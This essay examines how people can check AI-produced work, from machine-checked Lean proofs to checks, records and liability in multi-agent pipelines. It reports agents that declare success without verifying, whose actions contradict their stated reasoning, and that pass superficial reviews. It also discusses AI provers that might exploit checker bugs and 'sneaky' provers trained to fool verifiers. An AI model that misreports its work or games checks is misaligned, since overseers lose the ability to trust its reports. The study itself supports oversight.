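On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof was about 17 million lines long. At ten seconds a line, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than 22 years to read it.

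The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, it proves that exact statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, ran similar checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found no errors. One of his checkers, nanoda, was written independently of Lean's kernel and accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on.

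These checks took little time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and a newer checker, con-leche, just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland also posted the proof as a plain data file, so other people can check it without compiling the original code. That saves time and avoids the risk of running a stranger's code, which compiling Lean code involves.

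Checking a proof of this size still takes a large computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's machine ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to one with 500 gigabytes. The recipient therefore relied on the producer for some of the computing power needed to check the proof.

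Anthropic soon made the Riemann proof easier to check as well. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. They also posted a more readable version of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed the next day that the short version proves the same theorems. Six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run.

Producers also need less time to write formal proofs than they used to. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. AI produced the Fermat proof in 11 days.

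### What people still have to confirm

The kernel establishes that a statement follows from certain axioms, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

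People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, includes a theorem that any prime number equal to 4 is odd. Lean accepts it because no such number exists.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. The statement is that if zeta is zero at a point s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the negative even numbers, then the real part of s is ½. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves this statement and not a similar one.

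Alpöge's release also supplies its own statements for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines these statements clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes real exceptions, so changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" would make the statement false. A person can check about 20 lines for such slips, but Xena reports that a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Checking takes little work only when the producer and the recipient already share vetted definitions.

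The axioms need checking because an author can declare any statement an axiom, including the theorem itself. A single command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. For the Riemann release, Rubinstein and Sutherland both found only Lean's three standard axioms: the axiom of choice, a rule that statements which imply each other are equal, and a rule for treating equivalent objects as the same.

A tool called Comparator automates much of this. Its settings specify the statement, the proposed solution and the permitted axioms, according to Reservoir, Lean's package index. The recipient can therefore write the statement and have the producer supply only the solution.

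### When the checker has a bug

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also got past a week-old copy of the checker nanoda, which had a different bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

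Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel accepted. Two days later, de Moura, Lean's creator, reported that an OpenAI system had found more mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. That partly answers Paulson, though these bugs were found by deliberately looking for them. An up-to-date second checker is still worth running when it takes half an hour.

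Con-leche, the faster checker, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close supervision. Users still have to trust Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof, and the software that compiles and runs con-leche, where a fault could produce a wrong answer. To guard against such a fault, the developers made a version in another programming language, Rust, which is unlikely to share it.

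AI systems that write proofs might look for such bugs instead of writing valid proofs. But Breitner, who supervised con-leche, hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

### A proved theorem and an unchecked paper

The Lean proof that often accompanies a paper written in ordinary language may not verify the paper's own argument, though readers may assume it does. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true theorem with a faulty proof, which factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked for the argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factors. This proof verified the theorem, but the written argument was still wrong.

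They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. A lemma in the paper bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives of another, whereas the closest Lean result uses five. This doesn't affect the main theorem, but a mathematician who used the lemma would be relying on something that Lean hadn't checked.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't cover the main theorem. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and Xena estimates that about 38 of these files don't even state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that they did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

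A proof can also be certain before people understand it. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, which he wrote with AI help, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove.

### Proofs for ordinary programs and actions

Proofs can cover software too, if someone can state precisely what it should do. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude, with human guidance, wrote about 6,000 lines of proof that a compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. The theorem covers only programs that eventually stop, so it does not apply to a server meant to run indefinitely.

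Two proposals extend the idea to AI agents' actions. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), a language model proposes an action, and a small program carries it out, checking set conditions before and after. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that the agent attach a short certificate that its action obeys the recipient's policy, which the recipient could check without seeing all the private data behind it. Both would work for a rule such as "pay only approved suppliers, and never more than £500", but they couldn't certify that a housing memo describes the research fairly, because nobody can write that condition in a form a program can test.

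### Cheaper and weaker evidence

Most work therefore needs something less demanding than a proof:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Cost to the producer | Cost to the recipient | How it can be empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The statement follows from the axioms | Formerly years of work, now sometimes days of computing | Minutes or hours of computing, plus reading the statement | The statement is trivial or means something else |
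| Test suite | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Writing and updating the tests | Running them and seeing what they cover | The tests expect whatever the code already does |
| Signed build record | Which source code and build service produced a file | Mostly a one-off set-up | An automatic check, once he has decided which sources to accept | The source code is faulty |
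| Component list | Which components the producer says are inside | Little, if software generates it | An automatic search for known flaws | It omits components, or nobody searches it |
| Source link with exact passage | The source contains those words | About a minute per citation while the source is open | About two minutes per citation | The passage is real but misleading out of context |
| Declaration of checking | Who claims to have checked | Seconds | Seconds | Nobody checked |

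#### Test suites

If a program passes 300 tests chosen at random from the inputs users will supply, the recipient can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one such input in 100. A program that failed more often would pass all 300 less than 5 per cent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that a program fails on fewer than one input in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests. Real test suites aren't random samples, and even curl's 200 or so automated jobs missed a serious flaw that appeared only in rare conditions.

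When the same AI system writes the code and the tests, a misunderstanding can end up in both. The recipient can add a few tests of his own, or plant bugs in the code to see whether the producer's tests catch them.

#### Build records and component lists

People usually download software as a finished program, not as the source code that its developers reviewed. A signed build record connects the two by listing the program's digital fingerprint, the version of the source code and the service that built the program. The recipient's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature.

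SLSA, a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades these records. At build level 1, a record only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service must sign it, and at level 3, the service must also keep builds from interfering with one another or reaching the signing key. A related framework, in-toto, covers a whole chain of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of its input and output files, and the recipient's software checks that the records match the plan and each other.

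Attestations are signed records of how someone made or checked a piece of work, and others can test them. An in-toto plan can include a code review, but the resulting record proves only that someone with the right key signed off on the code, not how carefully they read it.

A component list, or software bill of materials (SBOM), gives the packages inside a product and their versions. When the curl project announces a flaw, a television maker with such lists can find the affected models in minutes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to list at least the components they include directly, though not necessarily the components inside those. An accurate list can still include a bad component, such as a malicious package that a developer installed because a chatbot invented its name.

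#### Passages and declarations

For documents, the consultant could attach the exact passage that supports each claim, with a link. This takes her perhaps a minute per citation, because she already has the source open. For the 40-citation memo, that adds £53 to her costs, but it shortens a gatekeeper's checks to two minutes each, which saves him £213. The total cost when both check then drops from £590 to £430, even if he finds no more errors than before.

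Passages also make it easier to catch a producer who didn't check. Suppose the consultant opened only 20 of her 40 sources and let a chatbot make up the passages for the rest. If the officer looks up five at random, he has a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one invented passage. Without the passages, looking up five sources would give him only a 24 per cent chance of finding at least one of the memo's two false citations. He can't check a passage, though, if he can't get access to the journal it came from.

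A declaration that someone has checked the AI output, which some court rules now require, gives the recipient nothing to test. A digital signature would prove who made the declaration but not that it is true. The declaration is useful because whoever makes it can be penalized if it is false.

### Where work came from and whether it is right

Build records and component lists show where a product came from, but even a perfect record of origin can accompany faulty work. A signed build record for the curl release that contained the serious flaw would have accurately confirmed that users received the code curl's maintainers approved, including the mistake.

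By contrast, the checkers would have accepted the Riemann proof from an anonymous author, since its correctness didn't depend on who wrote it. Fingerprints were still useful because they let dozens of people confirm they were all checking the same file.

A record of origin can also help the recipient decide what to check first. If Deloitte's Australian welfare report had come with a record showing that staff used AI to complete the citations, the department would have had good reason to start with the footnotes.

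### Training models to write checkable answers

A tool maker could train its models to write answers that are easier to check, instead of adding evidence afterwards. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school maths problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became so convoluted that people given 45 seconds to judge each one were noticeably less accurate than before the training.

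They then trained the model, the "prover", against a much smaller "verifier" that judged whether its solutions were correct. They rewarded the prover for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in a "helpful" role and wrong solutions in a "sneaky" role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest sneaky ones. A good verifier has to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject every wrong one (soundness).

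Over several rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only the small model, not people, as the verifier. In a pilot test that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws, people became worse at spotting the errors in the sneaky solutions. The training worked when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by computing power. It failed when the verifier was ten times smaller than the low end of that range or as large as the prover.

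The helpful model, trained to give checkable answers, solved about 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid most of it by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their tests, which used much smaller models, the pair got 56.9 per cent of problems right, compared with 57.0 per cent for the solver alone and 22.3 per cent for their version of the 2024 method.

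The rewriting model keeps the solver's wrong answers too, so about 43 per cent of the answers were still wrong. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could spot the wrong answers, though spotting them is the main reason to want checkable answers.

These methods may help less with factual work. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measured how well weaker models could finish a task from part of a stronger model's reasoning. This predicted how well weak models could verify step-by-step reasoning in maths and logic, but it was a weaker predictor for reasoning based on facts. Unlike a maths solution, a factual argument can't be fully checked from its text alone, because even a clearly argued paragraph about landlord licensing can cite a study that doesn't exist.

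## Who should check what when AI agents pass work to each other?

An AI agent that receives a paragraph from another agent often has only the text, so it can't tell whether a cited study exists or whether a figure matches its source. Suppose the housing consultant now uses a pipeline of five agents. One searches for studies, one extracts figures from them, one calculates what the figures would mean for the city, one writes the memo, and one edits it. An orchestrator assigns the tasks and combines the results.

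A study reports that complaints about damp fell by 13 per cent after licensing, but the extraction agent records 30 per cent. The city gets 2,000 complaints a year, so the calculating agent predicts 600 fewer instead of 260. The writing agent puts the 600 in the memo's opening sentence. The editing agent finds the same number on every page and approves the memo. The 30 per cent no longer appears anywhere, and no source contains the number 600, so a reader can check it only by working out how the pipeline produced it.

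*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measured this kind of spread by planting an error in the first agent's instructions and counting how many agents adopted it. In chains of agents, the number rose step by step. An agent that receives the error from several others is more likely to adopt it. If each message has an independent 30 per cent chance of passing the error on, three messages together have a 66 per cent chance.

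### Three risks of combining agents

The FRC's guidance on AI in auditing describes three "combination risks", which arise when components of an AI system use each other's output or when a single component runs repeatedly.

Amplification risk is the risk that later steps magnify a small error. For example, if one agent rounds a fall of 2.6 per cent to 3 per cent, and the next applies the rounded figure to 50,000 complaints that cost £400 each to handle, the second agent overstates the saving by £80,000.

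Information distortion risk is the risk that meaning changes over several steps, even though each component works as it should. Suppose a study finds that licensing may have reduced complaints in one district. A summary leaves out "may have", and a summary of that summary leaves out the district. Each is a fairly reasonable shortening of the text before it, so a checker that compares each summary only with that text could pass both. To catch the changes, the checker has to compare the summaries with the original study.

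Interface risk is the risk that components don't communicate as intended, for example because one reports complaints per month and the next reads them as complaints per year. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a supervising agent that told a phone agent to log in with an email address. According to the phone app's documentation, the username was a phone number, but the phone agent reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervising agent didn't ask why, and the task failed after repeated attempts.

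### How an orchestrator can go wrong

Even if every other agent does its job, the orchestrator can spoil the result. The FRC gives it up to four responsibilities, each with its own typical faults:

| Responsibility | What can go wrong | Example in the housing pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the goal | It leaves out part of what the person wanted | The council also asked about rents, but the agents study only complaints |
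| Designing the work | Faulty reasoning produces an unsuitable plan | The plan compares cities with and without licensing but ignores how they differed beforehand |
| Combining outputs | It invents a conclusion and attributes it to another component, often with too much confidence | The memo says the analysis shows that licensing pays for itself, which no agent calculated |
| Managing repetition and feedback | The goal drifts as the orchestrator compresses the original request to save space | "Does licensing reduce complaints?" becomes "Find evidence that licensing reduces complaints" |

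If the task is always the same, the designers can fix the plan in advance, which usually lowers the risk but makes the system less flexible. The FRC also suggests testing the final output against the initial goal. That test should use the consultant's original request, because the orchestrator's latest version of the request may no longer match it.

### Ten steps with a 2 per cent error rate

Suppose a pipeline has ten steps, and each has a 2 per cent chance of introducing an error that makes the result faulty. The chance that all ten go right is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent, so 18 per cent of results are faulty.

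A check with 80 per cent recall after every step cuts the error rate per step from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Over ten steps, the share of faulty results falls to 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or about 4 per cent. A single check at the end does about as well if it has the same recall. But if later steps have made the errors harder to find and the final check's recall is only 40 per cent, about 11 per cent of results remain faulty.

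| Checks | Number | Faulty results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18% |
| After every step, 80% recall | 10 | 4% |
| At the end, 80% recall | 1 | 4% |
| At the end, 40% recall | 1 | 11% |
| After steps 5 and 10, 80% recall for errors since the last check | 2 | 4% |

The last row shows that a pipeline needs checks only before the steps that make errors hard to find, such as turning figures into prose.

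These figures assume that errors are independent, that no agent corrects an earlier error by chance, and that someone correctly fixes every error a check finds. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes similar assumptions when it formally models a central checker, including a roughly constant detection rate. In practice, one misleading source can cause several errors. A single final check may also take more work than a check on one step, because it has more to cover.

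The figures also leave out false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound work, ten checks will raise at least one false alarm in 40 per cent of faultless runs, compared with 5 per cent for a single check. Even without false alarms, ten checks are better than one late check with 40 per cent recall only if a faulty result costs more than about 130 times as much as a check.

Removing steps also reduces the share of faulty results, which is why the FRC recommends pruning unnecessary ones. With seven steps instead of ten, 13 per cent of results would be faulty without any checks. Better models lower the error rate per step, but people may then give them longer tasks. At 0.2 per cent per step, a pipeline with 100 steps again produces faulty results 18 per cent of the time.

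### Early and late checks in an experiment

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested whether errors become harder to find as work passes between agents. In their pipeline, one agent extracted figures from company filings, a second calculated changes and ratios, a third wrote a report, and a fourth reviewed it without access to the filings. After the first step, they planted 346 wrong figures across 140 questions, changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o, also working without the filings, found 72 per cent of the errors in the first agent's output but only 51 per cent in the final report.

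They then ran the pipeline with a simple program that compared its figures with reference values:

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 26 of 140 | 28 of 140 | 96 of 140 |

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of early checks, because the check at the end could flag errors but nothing could then remove them from the report. The program also had reliable reference figures, which many real pipelines lack. Nearly 40 per cent of the planted errors disappeared without any check, so the ten-step example is too pessimistic in assuming that errors always survive.

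The results for each hand-off are more informative. The three checks flagged 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 per cent of the planted errors, but only about a quarter of the errors were still in the text at the third check, partly because of the earlier checks. The 10.7 per cent figure therefore doesn't support Singh and Pawar's conclusion that nearly nine in ten errors escape once they are part of a narrative. Of the errors still present at each check, the three checks found roughly 78, 74 and 43 per cent. The last figure may be low partly because two similar checks had already missed those errors. Still, the fall is close to the one from 80 to 40 per cent in the ten-step example, and it came mainly after the writing step.

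Finding an error didn't always fix it. Only one of the program's 266 interventions was a false alarm, but in 87 of them the next agent left a gap instead of using the corrected figure. Singh and Pawar suggest giving the next agent the correct value instead of a note about the mistake.

Some agents pass on more of an error than others, so a designer also needs to know where extra evidence would help most. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with and without a planted error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. Their model combines these measurements along the pipeline. In a simplified version, if one agent passes on 90 per cent of a discrepancy and the next passes on half of what it receives, 45 per cent of the original discrepancy reaches the end.

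Across six kinds of workflow, the model's predictions of how strongly a system would respond to errors had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured responses, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent the model picked raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16 per cent more tokens, the units of text that language models process. The baseline used no retrieved evidence, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent.

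### Why agents' own checks fail

Cemri and colleagues examined records of more than 200 tasks in seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. People labelled about the first 150 records, and an AI model labelled the rest. Missing, incomplete or incorrect verification made up 13.5 per cent of the failures. This figure understates how often checks failed, because when a checker missed an error from an earlier step, the researchers attributed the failure to the earlier step.

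One of these systems, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents as programmers and reviewers. It produced a chess program that passed every review but accepted illegal moves. The reviewing agent had checked superficial features, such as whether the code compiled, but not whether the program followed the rules of chess. Adding a check against the overall goal of each task raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6 percentage points.

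Those systems used models from 2024, but a study of newer models found a similar problem. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, examined 310 records of agents diagnosing faults in computer systems. Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure across three models. The agents often "declare victory" without checking the facts, although some runs with this fault still succeeded. Sebin and colleagues recommend ending a run only when outside evidence confirms success, for example when the original alert has cleared. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) similarly proposes that an ordinary program should control verification and decide when to stop, while the language model only reasons about causes.

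### How the structure affects errors

A designer can also connect agents in ways that give them more chances to check each other. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five structures on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of structure, model and task:

| Structure | Average turns per task | Success rate | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
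| One agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, whose outputs a program joins without comparing them | 11.4 | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 26.1 | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Agents under an orchestrator | 27.7 | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| An orchestrator plus direct contact between agents | 44.3 | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not how many times more wrong answers independent agents gave. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* quotes the same figure beside a theorem that, under its assumptions, n agents can't fail more than n times as often as one. The main experiments used at most four agents, so that limit would be four. Independent agents failed 63 per cent of the tasks and a single agent 53 per cent, which is about 1.2 times as many. The amplification figure by itself had no significant effect on success once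 Kim, Gu and colleagues controlled for other features of each system.

The orchestrator reduced some kinds of error. The rate of context omissions, in which an agent ignores something established earlier, was 8.3 per cent with an orchestrator and 24.1 per cent with independent agents. Logical contradictions fell from 16.8 to 9.1 per cent. But the overall success rate was no better than a single agent's, and each task took almost four times as many turns.

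Results for individual tasks differed widely from the average. With an orchestrator, success on financial analysis rose from 35 to 63 per cent, because agents could research different parts of a question separately. On a planning game in which each move depended on the last, success fell from 57 to 28 per cent. The housing consultant might therefore use several agents to search different databases, but she should be wary of splitting one calculation between them.

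### Four places to put the check

A pipeline's designer can ask the sending agent to attest to its work, have the receiving agent validate what it gets, add a separate verifier (or use the orchestrator as one), or have a person check the work before it leaves the system.

| Who checks | Errors it can see | Cost | How it fails | Closest field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending agent | Misread sources and gaps in its own search, while the sources are open | One check per output, however many agents use it | It certifies work it didn't check | Courts, where the filing lawyer signs |
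| Receiving agent | Missing data, wrong units and contradictions, but false facts only if it can open the sources or the facts look implausible | One check by each agent that receives the output | It accepts a plausible figure | Software, where manufacturers examine the components they use |
| Separate verifier or orchestrator | Whatever its evidence covers, including conflicts between agents | Another agent or program, and more messages | It checks something superficial or makes the same mistakes as the other agents | Auditing, where an outsider tests the company's figures |
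| Person at the boundary | Whether the work suits its purpose, and buried errors if the records lead back to the sources | A person's time for every piece of work | He or she approves work unread | Science publishing, where authors answer for the whole paper |

#### The sending agent

The sending agent can check a figure most easily because it already has the source open. But an agent that declares success without checking would presumably vouch for its work just as readily, so it needs to attach evidence that something else can test. If the extraction agent has to attach the sentence from the study that contains the figure, a simple program can compare the 30 in its output with the 13 in the sentence and reject the figure before the next agent uses it. The agent might invent the sentence too, so the program should fetch the study and look for the sentence there.

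#### The receiving agent

The receiving agent is well placed to catch interface errors because it has to use the data. Rules can do much of this checking. The FRC suggests requiring outputs to follow a set format, fall within plausible ranges, cite their sources and have consistent numbers. In the housing pipeline, a rule could reject any complaint count that doesn't specify the period it covers.

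Plausible errors are harder to catch without the source. Singh and Pawar asked four models to look for the planted errors straight after the first step, when they were easiest to find, and the models found 51 to 87 per cent of them. They did best on changed percentages, which were often obviously implausible, and generally worse on dollar amounts.

Models may also miss more errors when checking isn't their main task. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached almost total consensus and corrected very few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. But in Singh and Pawar's test, a larger model (397 billion parameters) found far more errors than a smaller one (70 billion). The two results are compatible if a capable model finds errors well when told to look for them but otherwise builds on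 what it receives. A designer should therefore make validation a separate step with its own instructions, not an extra line in the writing agent's prompt.

#### A separate verifier or the orchestrator

A verifier can open the original sources to catch gradual distortion that comparisons between neighbouring steps miss. It should also use different evidence or a different method from the other agents, because models make some of the same errors. The orchestrator can compare several agents' outputs, but it shouldn't be the only agent checking its own summary. If it attributes an invented conclusion to the calculating agent, it may well approve that conclusion when it checks the summary.

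*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that superficial monitoring can make an unreliable system look more trustworthy. It recommends checking evidence, preserving disagreements between agents, and having people review high-risk work. If two agents extract different figures from the same study, such as 13 and 30, the verifier should show the consultant both instead of averaging them, because the average would also be wrong.

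#### A person at the boundary

The consultant knows what the council asked for and what it will do with the answer, so she can notice that a memo about complaints leaves out rents. But she can't check everything in a fast pipeline. If the pipeline produces 200 memos a week and she works 40 hours, she has 12 minutes for each memo, or 18 seconds for each of its 40 citations. The FRC notes that people's decisions at such control points can also cause faulty output if they don't understand the task or show automation bias.

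With source passages attached, she could check the four most important citations in each memo in eight minutes, which adds up to about 27 hours a week. The rest of the checking has to happen earlier. In the housing pipeline, the extraction agent could attach a source passage to every figure, and a program could check the figures against the studies before any calculation. A separate model could then compare the finished memo with the sources and the original request. The consultant would decide whether the memo answers the question and open the sources for the claims that the council's decision depends on.

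### Who answers for an agent's mistake

Courts can fine lawyers, arXiv can ban authors, and regulators can penalise auditors, but these penalties give an AI agent no reason to be careful. A developer can retrain an agent or switch it off, but a person has to decide to do so and pay for it. A named person or firm with something to lose therefore has to be responsible for each agent's duties. The Linux kernel's ban on sign-offs by AI agents follows the same principle.

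The named person shouldn't automatically be the last one to approve the work, such as the consultant with 18 seconds per citation. If her employer set the pace and placed the checks, the employer should answer for errors that nobody could catch in the time allowed. She should answer for approving a memo that obviously ignores the council's question. She also needs the authority to stop the pipeline, since otherwise she would answer for output she can't control.

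Responsibility for a pipeline also covers what its agents may do and which permissions they may pass on to other agents. The FRC describes rules that limit which actions a system can take, which tools it can use, and when it needs a person's authorisation. If the consultant authorises an agent to spend up to £500 on data, that agent shouldn't be able to authorise five others to spend £500 each. A program should keep the running total, because agents can lose track of their goals and could lose track of a budget in the same way.

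People may approve requests without reading them if a system sends too many. That is a good reason to require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as sending the memo to the council. An agent can search another database without approval, within a fixed limit.

### Tracing an error to its step

The person responsible can't fix a pipeline without knowing which step failed. The FRC recommends requiring the system to record its current state, its goal and its key intermediate outputs, mainly to stop components from straying from the task. This record can also help trace an error. The consultant could trace the 600 complaints back to the 30 per cent, and the 30 per cent back to a study where the figure is 13. She could then test the explanation by changing 30 to 13 and rerunning the later steps.

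A useful record would include each agent's input and output, the sources it opened, its model version and instructions, and the result of every check. The software that runs the pipeline should produce this record, because agents' accounts of their own work are unreliable. An agent may write that it will open a study and then not open it. In 14 per cent of the failures Cemri and colleagues classified, an agent's actions didn't match its reasoning.

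Such records are long. Those that Cemri and colleagues examined averaged more than 15,000 lines, so someone who spent two seconds on each line would need over eight hours to read one. Researchers are developing ways to search them:

- *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) splits each agent's response into single claims and follows each claim from agent to agent.
- *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates how likely each agent is to be wrong, based partly on how likely the agents it relied on were to be wrong.
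- *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes a model trained to find the responsible step from runs that researchers had replayed with changes or planted faults.

Following risk over several steps improved the second method only a little. In sequential systems, it made the method three percentage points more likely to rank a random wrong output as riskier than a random right one. Risk scores like these can help a person decide where to look first, but they are too weak to determine who should be held responsible for an error.

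A record can also show that no single step was at fault. If one agent's summary left out "may have" and the next agent's left out the district, the designer who chose to have one agent summarise the other's summary is more responsible than the developer of either agent.

### Agents that belong to different firms

Within one firm, a manager can inspect every step. But suppose the consultant's search agent pays another firm's agent £20 to extract figures from 60 studies. The consultant sees the figures but not the instructions, failed searches or checks. That firm may refuse to share its records of these because they contain trade secrets or other customers' information.

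Testing each firm's agent separately isn't enough. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that interactions between agents can make existing failures more common and create new ones. For example, the data firm's agent and the consultant's calculating agent might each be accurate but use different definitions of a complaint.

The two firms could handle this much as payroll firms and their clients do. The data firm would state which checks it makes and their measured recall, and list the checks it leaves to the consultant. They would agree on definitions, units and how long each must keep its records. The data firm could keep most of its records private but supply the source passage for each figure, the part the consultant can test most easily.

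The council and the firms also have to decide who pays if a wrong figure costs the council £20,000. If each firm pays only for errors its own agents introduce, each has a reason to check its own work. But the council would have to prove which firm's agent made the error, using records it doesn't hold. It might also recover nothing if the meaning changed gradually and every agent worked as intended.

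Making every firm in the chain liable for the whole loss would spare the council from tracing the error and give each firm a reason to ask the others for good records. But a firm that charged £20 could then owe £20,000 for a use it knew nothing about. Judge Cardozo had a similar worry about making auditors liable to lenders they didn't know of. Careful data firms might raise their prices sharply or refuse to supply agents whose purpose they don't know, while firms with few assets would carry on as before.

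Htin's proposal to presume the developer negligent when an AI system causes unexplained harm would help a council that can't trace the error. But with several developers in the chain, a court would still have to decide which of them the presumption covers. The presumption would also do little to make the consultant careful about how she combines their agents.

A better starting point is to make the consultant liable to the council for the whole memo and let her recover her losses from any supplier whose agent caused the error. The council then has one firm to pursue, and the consultant has a reason to choose careful suppliers and check how their work fits together. She also knows more than the suppliers do about how the council will use the memo.

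The consultant may be unable to recover most of her loss from the data firm. If the firm's terms limit its liability to its £20 fee, she has to bear the other £19,980. The firm then has little reason to check, even though it could do so most cheaply. It might accept a higher limit for errors that are easy to prove and within its control, such as a figure that doesn't match the attached passage. The consultant would still bear the risk of misusing a correct figure.

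The council would still bear the loss if the consultant couldn't pay. It could require her to carry insurance. An insurer that had to cover the £20,000 might ask where the checks were and how many planted errors they had caught.
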